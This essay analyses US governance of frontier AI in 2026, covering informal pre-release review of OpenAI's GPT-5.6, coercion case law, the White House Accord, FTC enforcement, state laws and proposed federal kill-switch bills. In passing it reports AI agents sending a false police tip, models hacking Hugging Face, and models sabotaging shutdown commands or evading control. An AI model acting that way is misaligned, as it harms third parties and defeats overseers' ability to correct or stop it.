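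The Foundation for American Innovation essay, published on the day of the preview, objects that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that even the administration did not know which safety practices would satisfy it. Officials finished their framework in August, but in October Conner listed basic questions in Lawfare that were still open, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may share its model with foreign governments.

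After 12 June it was unclear whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the request to OpenAI showed that the policy covered the whole industry. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds security review before release reasonable in principle but objects to how this one ran in its first eight weeks. She argues that it had no legal basis beyond official pressure and that laboratories probably calculated "that resisting costs more than complying". She contrasts this with older export rules, which published the encryption strength at which a product needed review, so companies knew their obligations even though the government kept its assessment methods secret.

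The White House replies that the companies agreed. OpenAI agreed both times, and it had its own reasons to want a model with strong hacking skills tested first. But agreement doesn't show that a company was free to refuse, because people also agree to things under threat.

A stronger objection is that no official is known to have told OpenAI what would happen if it refused. The day after the export letter, Digital Today relayed a report that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other AI companies. An official attributed the controls to Anthropic's refusal to fix its models. Jeffrey Kessler warned Congress that the Commerce Department had "tools at our disposal" in July, after OpenAI had accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, so his warning can help explain only later decisions, such as the one on Astra.

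The administration's defenders can also argue that it used existing powers case by case and created no system. Four days before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that rivalled Mythos at hacking tasks. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) observed that OpenAI met far less political resistance than Anthropic had. A licensing system would presumably have treated similar models alike, so the objection to the word "system" is fair. But inconsistency does not make a request easier to refuse, and a developer that cannot predict when officials will act has more reason to ask them first.

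### How to tell consent from fear

The best evidence would be a developer refusing an official request to delay a covered model. If the developer launched on its own schedule and faced no consequences, the claim of de facto licensing would be much weaker, but if the Commerce Department then sent an export letter, the claim would be almost proved. No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request since the controls on Anthropic.

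Documents could also settle the question. A memo in which OpenAI's lawyers weighed the risk of export controls would suggest that the company acted out of fear, while one in which its engineers asked for more time to test would suggest that it agreed willingly. Officials might have mentioned the Commerce Department's powers in their messages, or expressly ruled out using them. It would also help to know whether the government conceded anything in the talks, since both sides normally make concessions when they bargain and Altman mentioned only OpenAI's.

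Some public evidence suggests that OpenAI felt pressure. The Information reported that Altman told staff the preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. If OpenAI had felt entirely free to launch, it could have released the model widely right away, so his reasoning makes sense only if he expected some obstacle. That obstacle could have been a public quarrel with the White House rather than a legal penalty.

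Other companies were nervous. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. An adviser to several frontier laboratories described them as "walking on eggshells". This is direct evidence of fear, but it comes from an anonymous source and concerns asking questions, not launching models. In the same report, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, claimed there was an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both widely available within two weeks, so it did not last.

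### Persuasion and coercion in the Supreme Court

Officials may try to persuade a company to do something they have no power to order, but they may not use threats to suppress speech they could not constitutionally ban. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then called to ask what he had done about the books, and he stopped selling them.

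The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, and the state argued that the distributor was free to ignore it. The Court rejected this because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It treated the notices as an informal system of prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the association's lawsuit to proceed. They held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered four factors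 that lower courts had used:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official had regulatory authority over the company;
- whether the company perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

None of these is decisive alone, and a threat need not be explicit.

A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it is to prove that pressure changed a company's decision. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' repeated demands that platforms remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started before many of their contacts with officials. The plaintiffs therefore could not show that the government had caused the removals they complained about or would cause more.

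### Vullo's factors and GPT-5.6

The known wording favours the government, since officials "asked" and Altman called the exchanges collaborative. According to a source, Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to have "approved" the model. That sounds more like a requirement, but the source was recounting a conversation, and "approved" may not be Lutnick's exact word.

The government's authority over OpenAI, however, suggests that the request was a command. The two offices that made it cannot punish a developer, but the Rhode Island commission could not punish a bookseller either. Lutnick could impose a licence requirement within hours, whether or not it would survive in court, and he had just used that power against OpenAI's closest competitor. He spoke to Altman two days before the launch.

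The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI perceived a threat. The company called its cooperation voluntary but publicly regretted the result. It might have said the same whether it felt threatened or was merely annoyed.

A claim would be weakest on the reference to consequences. Vullo allegedly offered leniency in return for compliance, but nobody has reported an equivalent offer or warning to OpenAI. A plaintiff would have to argue that the letter to Anthropic made a warning unnecessary. The law firm Spencer Fane argues along similar lines that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive in practice. That argument might be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, when judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. To win at trial, the plaintiff would probably need internal messages that tie the request to a possible penalty.

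### Whether releasing a model is speech

All three cases are about the First Amendment, which protects speech. No amount of pressure on a factory to delay a new engine would violate it. A plaintiff would therefore have to persuade a court that releasing GPT-5.6 was a form of expression.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment can protect source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another. Weights are lists of numbers that people cannot read as they read source code. OpenAI also does not publish the weights of GPT-5.6, but sells access to the running model.

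The argument that a model's answers are speech looks stronger, since they are made of words and users have an interest in receiving them. But in May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, calling First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. Ball wanted lawyers to find cases that would show that creating and using frontier AI is protected expression.

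A First Amendment claim might fail even if a court ruled that models are speech. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its views on guns, whereas the reported worry about GPT-5.6 was that it could help people break into computers. Courts are much more tolerant of measures aimed at a product's function than of measures aimed at its message. The claim would be far stronger if officials had made a release depend on how a model answered political questions, which is one of the abuses Conner fears.

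### Why a court may never decide

A company could try to avoid the question of speech by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but it would then have to identify a "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Formally advisory documents sometimes qualify. In *Bennett*, the Court held that wildlife officials' opinion on how a federal irrigation project would affect two endangered fish species was final, because the agency running the project would have risked penalties by ignoring it.

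The request to OpenAI probably meets neither requirement. Officials made it while testing was still under way, and refusing had no legal consequence. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held that recommended methods for surveying a rare butterfly were not final, because builders had no legal duty to use them even if they felt they had little choice. The White House offices might also argue that they only advise the President and so are not agencies under the Act. Judge Rita Lin did treat Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's social media post about Anthropic as final, but Hegseth had used the post to announce a ban.

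A First Amendment claim does not need a final agency action, so a plaintiff could avoid this problem by bringing one, but the claim would depend on the unsettled question of whether a model is speech. Before any of this happened, Just Security had described the June order as an attempt to bypass judicial accountability. An informal request bypasses it more effectively than the order does, because it leaves a judge little to review.

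OpenAI would have the most obvious injury, but it is an unlikely plaintiff. It has said its cooperation was voluntary and would have to argue otherwise, and it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model. In July Altman predicted that the process would be "much smoother" next time. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI floated giving the government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion, to ease tensions, though Altman said reports of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

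### Whether customers or competitors could sue

Ball also asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to sue. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued even though the notices had gone to their distributor. The Court allowed this partly because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to sue, which would leave the publishers' rights undefended. An AI developer has much more at stake than that distributor had, but its reluctance to sue likewise leaves rights undefended.

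The best plaintiff is probably an American security company that wanted GPT-5.6 and did not get it while a competitor did. Its injury would be the business it lost during those 13 days. It would have an advantage over the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because Altman publicly attributed the limited launch to the government's request and said OpenAI had planned an open one. *Bennett* recognises an injury caused by government action with a "determinative or coercive effect" on someone else. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of rules that applied only to carmakers, since fewer petrol cars would predictably mean lower fuel sales. But those rules were binding, and a customer of OpenAI would still have to prove that the request was coercive. Foreign customers outside the US would have a harder time, because the Court has held that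 foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

Rival developers are less promising plaintiffs because a delay to GPT-5.6 helps them. A rival could claim an injury if officials held back its model but let a competitor release a comparable one, as Anthropic might have argued when GPT-5.5-Cyber came out while Fable 5 was offline. But that rival would also depend on the government's goodwill.

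Any of them would also face a timing problem, because OpenAI ended the preview long before a court could have ruled, and judges normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to stop. They make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. The thirteen-day preview was short enough, but an excluded customer would also have to show that officials would probably keep it out of another one.

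## The September 2026 accord and self-regulation

Officials made their June request to OpenAI in private, and its exact terms are still unclear. Three months later, the administration obtained public promises from six technology executives, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump after a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. The accord is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, a Utah news outlet. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

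### Four layers of control and no penalties

Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Officials and the companies agreed on the dates in the last column at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

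| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for this by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
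| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories accepted no penalty for breaking these promises. They called for "robust" internal controls but did not define the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but not on a common auditor or testing method. Auditors report to the company's own board, and no clause requires anyone to publish the findings or show them to the government. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", but the accord does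 not provide for companies to review one another.

The signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law, but it is notable that Trump signed it, because earlier the same day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

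The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the promise to meet regularly raises antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The President's signature does not by itself protect the companies from such suits.

### An alternative to regulation

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). He also told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Existing law does apply to AI companies, but those agencies mostly act after someone has broken a law, and no federal law requires a developer to have its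 safety controls audited.

Vice President JD Vance made the argument more fully. He said developers who think they are building something terrible should stop rather than ask the government to regulate them. He doubted that an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration would work, because most officials know far less about the products than the people who build them. IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield* reports that he wanted companies to remain open to lawsuits over harmful products and named the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as agencies that could act. He also warned the largest developers against forming a "cartel", a warning in tension with the Accord, under which they meet to set standards.

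Amodei, one of the signatories, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, still an informal adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Accord is easy to confuse with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which Trump signed the same day to change the government's term for AI. The order does not address audits or model releases, and Crowell & Moring note that it leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged. It could still have a legal effect, because Trump gave officials 60 days to draft a statutory definition of "super intelligence". If Congress enacted one, it could change which systems fall under laws that rely on the current definition of AI.

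### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. His post, reproduced in AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), named four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. A day later, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord.

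The Force has 120 days to review AI's risks and existing laws and recommend a response, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force's charter calls for dealing with threats while preventing overregulation. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

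After the group's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said members had agreed on a "protocol and path" for making sure companies carried out the Accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force also asked the President's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The December deadlines came about seven weeks after the meeting.

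### Are monitored deadlines still self-regulation?

Whether the Accord is self-regulation depends on who writes the standards, who checks them and who can punish a failure. Under the Accord, each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. The government agreed on dates with the companies and can ask whether they met them, so it now does a little of the checking. Nobody has formal power to punish a company that misses a date.

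Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, has cited finance as a model, where regulators and the industry worked out together how to measure risk. American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves through a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). But federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, the SEC approves its rules, and FINRA can fine or expel members. The Accord has no equivalent powers, so it is still self-regulation, even though it includes dates.

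In practice, companies may have less freedom than the text suggests. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification and remediation were "not optional" and called them a national security obligation, according to KSL. The reported statement cited no law creating such an obligation.

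Anthropic also has more to lose than the other signatories. In a 30 June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose export controls if the company broke its security commitments. The letter predates the Accord, but he could treat failure to set up the promised internal controls as a breach. The other five companies are not known to have received such a letter.

### How the FTC could enforce a promise

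Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. If a company publicly promises an audit and then skips it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers. The commission doesn't need a rule about AI audits to do this, because its case would rest on the company's own promise.

Under a policy statement on deception that the FTC issued in 1983, it would have to show that:

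1. the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead customers;
2. customers who believed it were acting reasonably;
3. the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their decisions about the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The September text would make the first point hard to prove, because a company could defend almost any controls as "robust" and almost any safety staff as an "empowered" team. The December commitments are much easier to test, because a company either has or has not hired an outside auditor by 31 December. The board meeting commitment is weaker, since a company that only "aims" to hold one can miss the date without having said anything false. Agreeing to specific dates therefore exposed the companies to more legal risk than they had in September, even though nobody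 added a penalty.

A company might also argue that the Accord was a political statement rather than a claim about a product. Zuckerberg made that argument harder for Meta when he posted that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. The FTC's case would be stronger if a company repeated the promise in its marketing or in documents for business customers.

Materiality is harder to predict. Under the 1983 statement, express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are presumptively material. A company could argue that customers don't choose a chatbot because of the company's board committees. That is plausible for someone who wants help with an essay, but less plausible for a hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records.

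Even if the FTC won, it generally could not fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It would usually obtain an order forbidding further misrepresentations and could seek penalties if the company violated it. Facebook, for example, settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A pledge can gain legal force this way, but it may take years. The FTC also cannot make a company sign a pledge, and a signatory could reduce its legal risk by openly withdrawing before breaking a promise.

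The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The agency took the first steps in this inquiry before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so the inquiry does not depend on the Accord. The ban on unfair practices could also cover harm from a rogue AI agent even if the company had made no promises.

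The FTC may not enforce the Accord aggressively. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports, in French, that a senior FTC official said of the companies to the New York Post, "we are not telling them to stop". Ferguson attended the signing and now helps lead the Force, so he would be enforcing a pledge that he is also helping companies carry out. But he has pursued cases against Meta and Amazon, and he thinks AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. The FTC seems unlikely to sue over a missed deadline alone. It would have a better reason to cite the Accord if an incident hurt customers and investigators found that the company had skipped the promised checks.

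### The promises of July 2023

President Joe Biden announced similar voluntary commitments in July 2023. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed first, and Nvidia joined that September. Of the six companies in Trump's Accord, only xAI had not made such a pledge before.

The 2023 signatories made eight commitments, including having insiders and outsiders test models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and publishing reports on what their models could and could not do. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who now co-directs the AI Now Institute, told the Associated Press that Trump's Accord lacks such specific guidelines for tests and transparency. The Accord is more demanding about corporate governance, since the 2023 companies did not promise board committees or audits of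 their internal controls.

The journalist Sanger (2026) compared the two agreements and identified another advance, a commitment to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. However, the Accord's clause on outsiders covers only an auditor or evaluator who makes independent assessments. OpenAI has separately committed to embedding assessors.

Compliance with the 2023 commitments was uneven. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it may protect its weights well and say little about how. But outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their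 promises, and they will have the same problem with Trump's Accord if companies keep their audits private.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". That was why Biden followed them with his October 2023 order, which made some reporting compulsory. Buchanan thinks the case for government action is even clearer now that AI is much more capable. He has consulted for Anthropic, which also favours legislation, but his account fits the order of events in 2023.

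### Cato's case for the Accord and the case against it

The Cato Institute, which had criticised the secrecy of the June framework, was much more positive about the Accord. It argued that companies can adapt their controls as models change, and that audits may reveal flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is hurt. It especially liked that developers can choose an auditor without a government licence. If something goes wrong, the audit records could help a court distinguish negligence from a real accident.

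The Accord could also acquire legal force through negligence suits, in which a court can compare a company's conduct with the normal practice of its industry. If most leading developers hire auditors, a plaintiff could cite a company's failure to hire one as evidence of carelessness, even if that company never signed the Accord. Cato expects courts to take time to establish such a standard and worries that a new developer could ignore the Accord in the meantime. It also objects that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually apply to them.

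Cato's most serious doubt is that the Accord sets out what companies should do but not what officials may do in response. Nobody has specified which agency decides whether controls are adequate, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Cato asks whether officials might use export controls against a company that fell short, as they did against Anthropic in June. A vague pledge with no stated penalty can therefore leave a company more exposed to arbitrary treatment than a rule with a modest fine.

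Critics who want stronger regulation think the companies keep too much control. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" when companies release new generations of models within weeks of each other. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies could unduly pressure the evaluators they hire. The Accord calls auditors "independent" but does not specify who may dismiss them or what happens if a company rejects their findings. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only regulation, legal liability and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks.

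Cato and these critics disagree about how much the government should be involved, but publishing the audits would partly address both complaints. Outsiders could check whether companies had kept their promises, and a company that had kept them could more easily contest an arbitrary penalty.

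## What a voluntary scheme cannot do: state laws and Congress

A developer that joins the June framework or signs the Accord still has to obey every state AI law that applies to it. At least 38 states had AI laws by January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The administration and much of the industry want one national standard instead. Only binding federal law can displace a state law, and the administration has mostly avoided making any for AI.

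### Why a federal policy cannot override a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airline deregulation, in which Congress also barred states from regulating prices, routes and services. Courts can also infer preemption if Congress has taken over a whole field, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. A federal regulation can also preempt state law, provided Congress gave the agency power to issue it.

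A voluntary framework meets none of these conditions. It imposes no duty that a state law could contradict, and Congress had no part in it. Federal officials could still argue that a strict state law frustrates their policy of regulating lightly, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three restaurant workers of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. The workers argued, among other things, that such prosecutions could upset federal immigration enforcement priorities. The Court ruled against them five to four, explaining that a state law must yield to a federal law, but not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers" (quoted by SCOTUSblog).

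The government fared better in an earlier case, *Arizona v. United States* (2012). The Court struck down parts of a state immigration law, and for one part it relied on the priorities in federal enforcement memoranda. According to SCOTUSblog, *Garcia* either rejected or narrowed that reasoning. Even *Arizona* would do little to help the government with AI, because Congress had passed detailed immigration statutes but has passed nothing comparable on frontier models.

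### The order of December 2025

Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws before Trump acted alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave work to four agencies:

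- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and to set conditions that would deny some broadband funding to states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its deadline ran from the publication of Commerce's list.
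- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. According to her memo, as described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

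In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. The state's law would require developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The department argued that the law compels and authorises discrimination, in breach of the Fourteenth Amendment, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). It could have made that argument without the December order, which gave its lawyers instructions but no new legal grounds. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a request to suspend it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports.

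The department had less success in Minnesota, where it supported xAI's challenge to a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the ban was enacted to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case, and the company appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither case concerns the state laws on frontier models.

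The other three agencies have produced less. Commerce's list was due on 11 March, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it in late April as something the department had been due to publish. The broadband condition is tied to a $42.5 billion programme. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) judged in June that the administration's preemption effort had stalled.

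The funding condition also has a legal weakness. Congress controls the terms of federal grants, as the Ninth Circuit held in the sanctuary cities case. The moratorium that senators removed in July 2025 had used broadband money to pressure states, so the President was reviving a condition the Senate had just rejected.

The FCC would have to find authority over AI models in a statute written for communications by wire and radio. An FTC policy statement would only be guidance, and a court would decide for itself whether a state law forces a company to deceive its customers. No public record suggests that either agency, or the order as a whole, had displaced a state AI law by early December 2026.

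### Did the order legislate without Congress?

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order an "illegal power grab" and introduced a bill to deny it funding. The case for his view is that Trump was using executive action to pursue a result that Congress had refused to enact. Mondaq makes the point in more measured terms. Congress chose to displace state law for airlines and car emissions, but here the executive branch is seeking the same uniformity through lawsuits and coordination between agencies.

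The administration's supporters can reply that the order only tells federal employees what to do. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it provides "tools" to push back against the most onerous state rules. Creating the task force also changes no company's obligations, according to Mondaq, because a state law stays in force until a judge blocks it.

This reply works for the task force, because the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law whether or not Congress has acted, and the judge decides. It works less well for the broadband money, because a state that fears losing a grant may repeal or weaken its law before any court has ruled. The December order also told White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws, which would hardly have been necessary if the President could preempt them himself.

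### California and New York

While federal officials negotiated a voluntary scheme, states made binding rules for the same companies. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws are similar because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought her state's closer to California's.

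| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Who oversees it | The state's emergency services office receives reports | A new office in the financial regulator |
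| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California also requires a public report on each new frontier model by its release and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Illinois has a frontier safety law too.

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before a launch. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that hides its safety plan or doesn't follow it, but gives nobody the power to postpone a launch. In June, federal officials got OpenAI to postpone one even though they had published no standard. A company can comply with both the June framework and SB 53, because California lets it redact details from its published documents to protect national security. That makes it even harder to argue that the framework overrides the state law.

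### What three federal bills would add

Three proposals would each give the federal government an express power to halt a dangerous model, which the June order does not. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft they released in June. Two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The third proposal is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises its terms.

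| Bill | Who decides | On what showing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Overridden on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports that concern catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No override reported |
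| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Overridden on much the same subjects |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft would leave officials unable to act against a model likely to kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act sets the same numerical thresholds, so the objection applies to it too. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft or extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

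The proposals differ most in who has to be persuaded before a model is suspended. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order and would bar every other federal agency from halting a model. These limits would suit Anthropic, which lost two models to a Commerce Department letter in June. Court review need not be slow, since judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but officials would have to show their evidence to someone outside the executive branch. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

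#### Court review and the June shutdown

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any hearing, and skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to share the evidence and bear the burden of proof. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days unless renewed, and have to be public, with redactions. The developer could then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

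Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without ordinary court review. But the Secretary would have had to explain the preliminary basis for the order, state what would end it, and send a copy to Congress within three days. On the public evidence about Fable 5, the Secretary would have had difficulty making a credible claim that more than 50 lives or $1 billion were at imminent risk.

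The bill would also make this procedure the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action that bypassed it. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release, which is broad enough to include some informal requests. But Commerce based its June letter on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and it could argue that the clause doesn't apply because this is a different ground from imminent catastrophe.

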